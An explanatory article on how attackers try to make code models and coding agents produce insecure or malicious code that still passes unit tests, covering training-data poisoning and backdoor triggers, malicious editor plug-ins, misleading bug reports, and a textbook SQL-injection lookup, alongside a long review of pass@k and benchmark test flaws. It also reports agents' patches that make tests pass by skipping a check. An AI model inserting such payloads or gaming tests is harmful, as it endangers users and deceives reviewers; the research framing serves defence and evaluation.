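# Malicious code that still works: functional correctness, unit tests and attack success in code-generating models

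## What an attacker needs from generated code

A code model is a language model that writes computer code. A completion tool such as GitHub Copilot sends the code around the cursor in the programmer's editor to the model, which proposes the next few lines for the programmer to accept or ignore. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and returns code to copy. Agents, as Kumari describes them in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, take an instruction, edit several files, run the tests and submit the result for review, with less human intervention.

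The use of agents has spread quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A person or a program then has to decide whether to merge each change into the project.

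That decision depends largely on automatic tests. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a finite set of such tests. Under continuous integration (CI), a server builds the project and runs its test suite on every proposed change before the change is accepted. In some projects, software then merges any change that passes, with no person involved.

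An attacker who wants insecure or harmful code in other people's software can try to get a code model to write it. The insecure or harmful part, called the payload, may be a weakness that the attacker plans to exploit later or code that does damage as soon as it runs. The payload is part of code that a stranger requested, so the attack can succeed only if that person chooses to keep the code.

### Where an attacker can act

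An attacker's earliest opportunity is the training data. Code models learn from code other people have published, and one large collection, The Stack, holds three terabytes of it from 30 million GitHub repositories. Poisoning means tampering with such data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual aim, a backdoor, in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then it produces the payload.

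Researchers disagree about how realistic poisoning is. Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who never accesses the victim's systems and only publishes tampered code where collectors of training data will find it. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, object that poisoning requires either a great deal of computing power or access to the training process, which most attackers lack. The two claims can be reconciled, because an outsider can publish code but can't make a particular company collect it, keep it through filtering and train on it.

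An attacker can also tamper with a pretrained model and publish the altered copy for others to download. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a paper on defending models that write hardware descriptions, cites earlier work on such attacks. It also cites work on code-suggestion models poisoned to suggest insecure patterns.

Jenko and colleagues describe an attack that changes the model's input without modifying the model. The attacker controls the text sent to the model, for example through a malicious editor plug-in that adds a short passage to every completion request without the programmer seeing it. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals, so the attack can target commercial services.

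An attacker can similarly use a bug report, with no software to install. On most public projects anyone can file one, and an agent may treat it as instructions. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can write the report but cannot alter the project's code, its tests or the agent. The report describes a real bug but misleads the agent into writing a patch that both fixes the bug and adds a security weakness. They assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that its reviewer is careless.

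Evidence from actual projects is thin so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues (the pages where users report bugs), pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of them were in issues. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords and access tokens from the agent's working environment, which does not require the agent to write any code for the project. At least one attack, a feature request for a small chat bot, did try to plant code by asking the agent to build in an undisclosed advantage for the requester. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed bug reports like those Chen and colleagues study, where the misleading content is in plain view.

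### Why broken code defeats the attack

If the model produces the payload but the surrounding code fails to run or does the wrong thing, a programmer who notices will delete the completion, and the payload with it. Programmers do seem to check for such faults. The Decoder reported in *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* that only 33% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier, and that most spent more time fixing it than they had expected. The survey covered attitudes and habits, and did not count discarded suggestions.

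Merge decisions suggest that failing tests make code less likely to be accepted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, 71% of which were merged. Most of the merged changes had few or no failing checks, and each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. The researchers also read a sample of rejected pull requests and identified failed builds or tests as the reason for 99 of the 562 they could still open. *VeeReview* (2026) reports a lower share from *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of bug fixes only, in which CI failure accounted for 21 of the 306 sampled rejections (6.9%).

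Both studies are observational, and a change that fails its tests may also be worse in other ways. Failed tests are also not the most common reason for rejection. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 228 pull requests were closed without any meaningful human attention. An attacker who hides a payload in a working patch has therefore removed one obstacle, but the patch may still be closed because nobody reviews it.

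The payload can also reach its destination and then fail to run. In July 2025 someone used an access token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for Visual Studio Code, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error in the malicious code. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the injected code as "inert". This code was in the tool itself and not generated by a model, but a generated payload can fail in the same way even when the rest of the program works.

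### Three things that may have to keep working

A claim that an attack "preserves functionality" may refer to the model, the code that carries the payload, or a training sample.

An attacker needs a compromised model to keep performing well on tasks where the attacker wants no payload. Most requests are of this kind, and users go elsewhere if the model gets worse at them. Jenko and colleagues therefore require their attacker to achieve a high rate of vulnerable code, keep the share of programs that pass tests close to what it was before, and add no noticeable delay. Similarly, Ye and colleagues require a backdoored model to do about as well on clean inputs as a model trained on clean data.

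A model that generally writes good code could still produce broken programs when its output carries the attacker's payload. Chen and colleagues require the same patch to pass every test in the project's CI and to contain the weakness. Jenko and colleagues define two main measures, but one counts vulnerable completions on one set of tasks and the other counts test-passing programs on a different set, so an attack could score well on both even if its vulnerable completions do not work.

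Poisoning a training sample by inserting a trigger changes the code's text, but Ye and colleagues require the altered code to do exactly what the original did. This is meant to get the sample past formatting tools, duplicate filters and human readers and into the training set. It doesn't show whether the trained model will write working code.

Which of these requirements matter depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Someone who files one misleading bug report doesn't change the model and has no training sample to disguise, so the attack depends entirely on a single patch. The plug-in attacker adds text to every request, which may spoil ordinary work. Someone who publishes a tampered model needs it to perform well in general and to produce usable payloads, but can train it in private, where nobody inspects the samples. An attacker who plants code in public training data may have to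 meet all three requirements, and has the least control over the result.

### A database lookup that passes its tests

A textbook case makes the problem concrete. A program needs a function that takes a user's name and returns that user's record from a database. Here are an unsafe version and a safe one, in the Python language:

```python
# Unsafe: the name becomes part of the query text
def find_user(db, name):
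    query = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()

# Safe: the name travels separately from the query text
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

Two tests come with the task. The test database contains one user, Alice.

```python
def test_known_user(db):
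    assert find_user(db, "Alice") == (1, "alice@example.com")

def test_unknown_user(db):
    assert find_user(db, "Zoe") is None
```

Both versions pass both tests, but they send the database different things. The safe version sends a fixed command with a question mark as a placeholder and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. The unsafe version pastes the name into the command and sends one string with no reliable boundary between the two. A quotation mark in the name ends the name early, and the database interprets the rest as part of the command. A user called O'Brien would get an error message. An attacker who carefully chooses the text after the quotation mark can change what the command does, and perhaps read or alter other people's records.

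A third test with the name O'Brien would have exposed the unsafe version. It would have been an ordinary functional test, but nobody wrote it. Jenko and colleagues illustrate their attack with nearly the same pair. The model they tested suggested the placeholder by default and the unsafe formatting when the request included the attacker's text.

The flaw in the lookup, SQL injection, is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. It also occurs without an attacker. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) describes a patch, generated in an ordinary evaluation of automated repair, whose approach could resolve the reported bug but introduced CWE-89. Code that is vulnerable by accident can be identical to a payload, but it is a payload only if somebody arranged for it to be there.

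### Stealth depends on who is looking

Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged that patch. A static analyser looks for weaknesses in code without running it, usually by matching patterns known to be risky. The patch's two tests don't detect the unsafe lookup, but an analyser can spot it fairly easily, so whether a payload is stealthy depends on the method used to look for it.

Analysers also raise many false alarms. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, three analysers produced over 1,383 alerts on the patches of one agent, OpenHands, but only 195 findings were confirmed by a majority vote among the tools. Part of that drop is double counting, since a flaw that two tools flag appears twice in the first total. Because of false alarms, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, matched Bandit's findings to CWE numbers and then reviewed every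 flagged case by hand. A flag also doesn't show that a weakness is exploitable. Chen and colleagues call code vulnerable if an analyser flags it, but exploitable only if the weak function is reachable and a specific input produces the bad behaviour.

Each group of attack researchers considers a different observer, and an attack that succeeds against one can fail immediately against another. Chen and colleagues call a patch stealthy if it is valid code that fixes the bug and passes testing. Jenko and colleagues consider the programmer using the suggestions, who would notice if they became slower or worse. Ye and colleagues consider whoever screens the training data, and they test their poisoned samples against both detection software and human readers.

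A human reviewer can catch what the tests miss. *SoK* (2026), a retrospective on a US government competition for systems that find and repair software flaws, reports that manual review found faults in 20 of 53 patches from one general-purpose agent and 26 of 57 from another, all of which had passed every automatic check. Those reviewers were looking for faults, and everyday review is less thorough. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests from a set of more than 33,000 by agents and found that projects merged many of the flawed ones. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that, of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, 78.9% were each handled by a single developer, who read the agent's code, fixed what needed fixing and merged it.

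## How researchers check that generated code works

Functional validity means that generated code does the requested job, as judged by a stated check. Studies of attacks use very different checks, so "the code still works" can mean anything from a computer being able to parse it to it giving the right answer on a thousand inputs.

### From parsing to proof

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, discuss a task that asks for a function returning the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a solution that looks right and is wrong. Here is a simplified version:

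```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body produces the correct answer. The second line converts that answer into a set, which can undo the sorting because sets don't keep their items in order.

The weakest check is whether the code parses, meaning that it follows the programming language's grammar. Parsing catches syntax errors, like the one that disabled the malicious code in Amazon's extension, but not misspelled variables or wrong answers. In languages such as Java, a compiler also checks that every name exists and that values have the right types. Python does little of this in advance, so a misspelled name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Running the code is a stronger check because it shows that the program can finish on at least one input without crashing. The function above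 passes both checks, even though it returns a wrong answer.

Passing a basic check can be a poor guide to whether code works. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked models to fix real bugs in large projects by writing patches, which are files that list edits to the code. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote patches that could be applied to the project's files on 43.07% of the tasks, but it fixed the bug on only 1.97%. SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model trained for the benchmark, wrote patches that could be applied more often (53.62%) but fixed the bug less often (0.70%).

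Researchers usually count generated code as working if it passes the tests supplied with the task, which shows that it gives the expected results on those inputs. ChatGPT wrote a function that should return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The function built its result from a set, which Python does not keep sorted, but it passed all the supplied tests because the lists were short and the set happened to come out in the right order. Liu and colleagues then ran it on a larger test suite. When both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6 in standard Python instead of 1, 6, 8. A larger suite covers more inputs, but a program can still be wrong on any input that nobody tried.

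Only a proof can show that a generated program is equivalent to a reference solution, meaning that the two give the same result on every allowed input. Liu and colleagues call such formal verification the ideal, but consider it hard even in narrow domains and much harder for arbitrary problems. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, although proofs are possible for particular pairs.

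A program proved equivalent to a reference solution would share any mistakes in that reference. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions in the benchmark they studied. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of them, a function for checking dates, lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999.

A proof that generated code is equivalent to a safe reference program would also rule out a malicious payload, provided the proof covered everything the code does and not only what it returns.

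### Similarity and perplexity do not measure function

Some attack papers compared the text of the generated code with a reference solution instead of running the code. They used BLEU, a score designed for machine translation that counts the words and short word sequences two texts share. CodeBLEU also compares the code's grammatical structure and how data moves through it. Both scores normally run from 0 to 100.

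Textual similarity to a correct reference program doesn't reliably show whether generated code works. A program that subtracts two numbers when it should add them differs from the reference by one character, while a correct program that replaces a ten-line loop with one built-in function may share almost no text with it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) examined programs written by Codex, OpenAI's early code model. They compared the BLEU scores, which measure text overlap with a reference, of programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

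In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained several small code models on clean and on poisoned data. One of them, CodeT5, wrote Python functions containing database queries. Trained on clean data, it scored 75.33 on BLEU and 80.10 on CodeBLEU. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it scored 74.72 and 80.00 on clean inputs, and it produced the payload for 96.97% of the inputs that contained the trigger.

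The scores show only that the model's ordinary output still resembled the reference, not that the attack had little effect on whether the code worked. They come from clean inputs, so they don't cover the programs that contained the payload. The attack success rate covers all triggered inputs, whether or not the resulting code would pass a test.

Other rows in the same tables are hard to interpret. With 2% of the data poisoned, the BLEU score of another model, CodeBERT, fell from 60.64 to 45.42, although the payload appeared for only 1.21% of triggered inputs. With 5% poisoned, the score was 55.84. Damage from poisoning would probably not shrink as more data was poisoned, and the paper lists only one random seed, so the dip at 2% may be due to chance variation in training. The paper's defence reduced the attack success rate on CodeT5 from 96.97% to zero, while BLEU fell by about 3 points and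 CodeBLEU by more than 6. These drops don't measure how many programs stopped working.

In the paper's code-repair task, the payload is an endless loop. CodeT5's attack success rate reached 99.47%, while its BLEU score on clean inputs fell only slightly, from 71.54 to 71.33. A program that hangs fails its tests, so a higher attack success rate on this task means less working code.

Perplexity is another substitute for running code. It measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It equals exp(−average log-probability per token), where a token is a word or part of a word. If a model's perplexity on ordinary code stays the same after an attack, the model still predicts existing code about as well as before, but this doesn't show whether the programs it writes will run.

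An experiment by Chen, Tworek and colleagues indicates how far perplexity can diverge from functional correctness. They drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex and selected the one with the highest average log-probability, which is the one with the lowest perplexity under that model. The selected program passed the tests on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% when the model wrote a single program, so low perplexity is some evidence that a program works. But at least one of the 100 programs passed on 77.5% of the problems, so on about a third of all problems the model had written a passing program and the selected one failed.

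### Pass@k and the pass ratio

A code model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a task, averaged over the tasks. A researcher could draw k programs for each task and record whether any passed, but the result would vary a lot from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, n, count the number that pass, c, and calculate for each task:

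pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k programs, and the numerator is the number of those groups in which every program fails. The fraction is the chance that a random group of k contains no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the group contains at least one.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 30% as the exact success rate would instead give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too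 low on average.

The result also depends on settings that vary between studies. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of StarCoder, one of the models, used 200 samples per problem for freely available models and 20 for models behind a paid interface. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses one sample per problem and removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, also affects the result. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts help when only one of many has to succeed. If researchers test the original and attacked models at different temperatures, some of the difference between them will come from temperature rather than the attack.

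Jenko and colleagues measure how much an attack reduces working code with the pass ratio, which is the attacked model's pass@k divided by the original model's. A ratio of 100% means that the attacked model passes as often as before. Suppose that, in the example above, only two of the ten programs pass after an attack. Pass@1 falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a ratio of 67%, while pass@5 falls from about 0.92 to 0.78, a ratio of 85%. The same damage looks much smaller when the model has five attempts. A programmer who sees one suggestion at a time experiences something close to pass@1, so a high ratio at large k is weak evidence that the programmer would not notice a decline.

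The ratio also leaves out the starting level. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 10% to 9% both give a ratio of 90%, though the first means nine fewer working programs per hundred and the second means one fewer. Because the ratio compares averages, an attacked model may score 100% even if it fails some tasks the original could solve, as long as it solves as many others that the original couldn't.

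### How the benchmarks judge a solution

Measuring pass@k requires a set of tasks with tests, and many studies use HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues published together with Codex. It consists of 164 Python problems, each with the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. The model writes the rest of the function, and a program runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host computer. The solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. When the model gets one attempt per problem, each problem changes the score by 0.6 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between an original and an attacked model means little.

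HumanEval uses handwritten problems because Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. HumanEval has since been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its solutions too. LiveCodeBench also runs solutions against tests, but it continually collects new problems from programming contest sites and records when each appeared. Evaluators can then limit a comparison to problems published after a model's training data ends. This is useful for studying attacks, because a model that reproduces a memorised answer may look undamaged even if it has become worse at solving new problems.

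Both benchmarks mostly involve short, self-contained programs. SWE-bench uses whole projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue text and the project as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests.

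SWE-bench then runs two groups of tests on the patched project. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The median task has 51 of these. The patch counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes essentially the same rule. Chen, He and colleagues apply the rule to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, in their study of misleading bug reports.

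A later subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that professional developers checked for OpenAI in 2024. The developers removed tasks with vague descriptions and tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. These faults make correct patches fail. Tests that were too weak received less attention, and researchers soon found many of them.

### Wrong code that passes

Liu and colleagues first showed the scale of this problem by adding tests to HumanEval. They had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs for each problem, altered these automatically to create about a thousand more, and compared each generated program's answers with those of a corrected reference solution. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require a person to work out the expected results. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by their count. GPT-4's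 score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its apparently correct solutions were wrong. ChatGPT, which had tied with one open model and beaten another, fell behind both.

Those scores are from 2023, and the models are no longer considered strong, but another experiment in the same paper suggests that executing a piece of code is much easier than finding an input on which it fails. Liu and colleagues selected small sets of tests from the large suite by different criteria. One set had 11.3 tests per problem and executed all the same branches (the alternative paths through the reference program) as the full suite. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it, only slightly less than on the original tests. Another set had 16.1 tests per problem, including tests that other models' code had failed. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on that set, close to its result with all 764 tests.

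SWE-bench has similar faults. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behaviour between the generated and human patches, and found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches.

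An issue can have more than one acceptable fix, so a patch that differs may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. Including the patches that failed the full tests, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by roughly six percentage points. The estimate depends on the inspected patches being typical of the rest.

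One of their examples resembles what an attacker would want, though it was accidental. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with ordinary coordinates sometimes raised an error about imaginary numbers. The human developers corrected the check that raised the error, while the tool's patch skipped it under the conditions described in the issue. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept invalid points.

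Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also generated new tests with a language model and compared each patch with the human one. They found 23 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Lite, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed on those tasks (28.4%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 such tasks, on which 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks found to have insufficient tests, so they are not comparable with the 11.0% above. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so a patch that crashed when only one input had missing values still passed.

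Some errors came from how SWE-bench reads test results rather than from the tests themselves. It searches the test software's output to determine which tests passed, and Yu and colleagues found that it misread entries spanning more than one line. Correcting this changed the recorded list of tests for more than half of the tasks in both subsets. In total, they found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as successes, and the corrections affected 40.9% of the entries in the Lite ranking and 24.4% in the Verified ranking.

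*SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to repair the tests systematically. It distinguishes code that no test runs from code that a test runs without checking the result closely enough. For the first problem, it traces which parts of the program a patch affects and generates tests for them. For the second, it creates plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them.

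### Correct code that fails

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%), which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Because the audited tasks weren't a random sample, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks, about 82, make up at least 16% of it.

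The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developers chose but the issue doesn't mention. A correct fix that uses another name therefore fails before any test runs. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes the same weakness in benchmark construction, where a test may "fail" before the human fix is applied only because it refers to something that doesn't exist yet, and such tasks can make models look less able than they are. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. For example, one human fix dealt with three separate issues, but the model received the text of only one.

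OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or details of the description for some tasks. Such a model may remember the function name that an unfair test requires, and so pass where an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Human engineers who reviewed the same tasks classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI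 estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some of these tasks instead accept incomplete fixes because their tests cover too little of the requested feature. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, which gives the company a reason to look for unfair failures. But its examples are specific enough for others to check, and the second audit reports faults that raise models' scores as well as faults that lower them.

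### How test errors distort the cost of an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect on functional correctness as the fall in the model's pass rate. Suppose the model's true rate of correct programs is p before the attack and q after it. Suppose also that, both before and after the attack, the tests accept a fraction a of the wrong programs and reject a fraction r of the correct ones. The measured pass rate before the attack is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, and the same formula with q in place of p gives the rate afterwards. The measured fall is therefore (p − q)(1 − r − a), so either kind of test error makes the fall in percentage points look smaller than it is.

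For example, suppose an attack reduces the true rate from 80% to 60%, and the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 20% of correct ones. The measured rate then falls from 66% to 52%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20. Rejecting correct programs lowers both rates in the same proportion, so on its own it leaves the pass ratio at 75%. Accepting wrong programs pushes the ratio towards 100%, because the attacked model produces more wrong programs and so gains more undeserved passes. With both errors, the measured ratio is 79%.

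The tests may well misjudge the two models' programs at different rates. An attack might cause mistakes mainly on unusual inputs, which weak tests are least likely to include. The tests would then accept a larger share of the attacked model's wrong programs, and the measurement would miss more of the real drop in correctness. Strict tests can instead overstate the drop, because an attacked model might write equally good code with different function names or a different structure, which the tests reject. Suppose its true rate of correct programs stays at 80%, but the tests now reject 20% of those programs instead of 10%. The measured rate falls from 72% to 64% (ignoring any wrong programs that pass), and the researchers would report an eight-point drop even though the code is as correct as before.

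The same errors affect any count of patches that pass their tests and contain a payload. If the tests are weak, the count includes patches that don't fix the bug. Strict tests can also exclude working patches that a maintainer might have merged.

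## Why code that passes its tests can still carry a payload

A project that merges code because its tests pass relies on a short argument:

1. The code gives the expected result on every input in the test suite.
2. So it is correct, meaning that it gives the right result on every input.
3. So it is safe to run.

Even if the first statement is true, the expected results are right, and the test software reports them accurately, neither of the other two statements follows.

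### From tested inputs to all inputs

A test suite checks only a sample of what a program can do. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) discusses a circuit in Dijkstra's university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs (about 18 quadrillion) would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show their absence. A function that accepts only the seven days of the week is an exception, since seven tests cover every input, but few useful programs have so few inputs.

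Dijkstra added that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, though nobody could know in advance which ones. An accidental error that affects one pair of numbers will therefore probably never matter, but someone who plants an error deliberately knows which pair to enter to trigger it.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, rate a program by how likely it is to fail in normal use, and they weigh each bug only by how much it adds to that likelihood. They acknowledge that this ignores how bad a failure would be. By their measure, a payload that needs a one-in-a-million input barely affects the program's quality, but an attacker can supply that input every time.

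Programmers usually choose test inputs that often expose mistakes, such as an empty list or the largest allowed number. Frankl and colleagues point out that such testing depends on the tester's assumptions about where bugs are likely. Someone looking for honest mistakes may have no reason to try the input an attacker has chosen.

### From correct to safe

Even if a program gave the right result on every input, whether it was safe would depend on what counts as "right". Frankl and colleagues define a specification as a set of pairs, each made up of an input and an allowed output. A program meets the specification if it produces an allowed output for every input that appears in the set. On any other input, it may do anything, even run forever, and still count as correct.

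They also model a program as a pure function, which takes one input, returns one result and stops, with no effect on later runs. They note that programs that store data, interact with users or have to respond in real time fit this model only somewhat artificially. A function that returns the right customer record and also sends a copy to a stranger would be correct under such a specification, because the specification lists only input-output pairs and doesn't cover sending copies.

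Security researchers therefore treat safety as separate from functional correctness. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses the term "security correctness" for confidentiality, integrity and availability: data stays secret, nobody alters it improperly and the system keeps running, even under attack. A programmer who asks for a function that looks up users will rarely add that no name entered may change the database command. That requirement applies to every possible name, so no finite list of examples can prove that the code meets it.

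Even when the instructions contain a prohibition, the tests may not check it. In an experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the language model Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Its instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but the public tests covered messages that a program should reassemble and none that it should refuse. In one condition, its three programs passed every public test but sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps. Of the attacks with a conclusive result, 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 succeeded against these programs. In another condition, its programs discarded messages with overlapping fragments, and 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attacks succeeded.

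Coding agents can write insecure code that passes its tests even when nobody has tried to make them do so. Bai and colleagues examined 1,030 runs by seven coding agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and confirmed 170 patches that passed the available checks but were insecure. In 48.2% of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% it had introduced a new weakness, and in 21.2% its protection was inadequate. In one task, an agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

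GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The checks also varied, and some confirmed only that the code had the right structure and could load the libraries it needed. Still, the cases show that an attacker doesn't have to invent a new kind of program.

### The attacker's problem

Chen and colleagues express the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which their attack, SWExploit, tries to solve. The attacker controls only the text of a bug report and looks for the report that leads the agent to write the most harmful patch. Chen and colleagues measure harm by running the patched program on an input the attacker chooses and comparing its behaviour with the harmful behaviour the attacker wants.

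The search accepts a patch only if the patched program returns the expected result for every input in the project's CI test suite. A patch that fails even one test does not qualify, however harmful it is.

A test suite checks only whether a program gives the expected results for the inputs in the suite. It doesn't limit what the program does with other inputs, what else it does while computing a result, or how long it takes. Adding a test can rule out harmful patches and never lets new ones through, so a larger suite leaves the attacker fewer options.

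### Four kinds of payload

A payload can satisfy that constraint in four ways, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

The code may do the requested job by an insecure method, as with the database lookup that pastes a name into its command and the patch that kept the dangerous call. The insecure operation runs during every test, but ordinary inputs give the right result. An awkward or hostile input can reveal it, as the name O'Brien does for the lookup. A static analyser can also find it if the code matches a known risky pattern, but a missing protection is harder to detect because there may be no suspicious line to match. Bai and colleagues reviewed only patches that an automatic check had flagged, so their 170 cases exclude weaknesses that matched none of the check's patterns.

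The payload can also be a side effect, where the function returns the right answer but also writes a file, changes a setting or sends data over the network. Most unit tests compare only the returned value, so they pass. To find the side effect, a tester can run the code in a sandbox that records file changes and network connections, or compare the system's state before and after the call. Neither method works if the side effect does not occur during the test.

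Some payloads change the program's behaviour only on inputs that no test uses, so the code passes the same tests as a clean version would. Testers can try many more inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted program, as Liu and colleagues did when they enlarged HumanEval. If the payload has its own lines of code, a tool that records which lines the tests execute will list them as unused. A careful reader may also notice a condition unrelated to the task.

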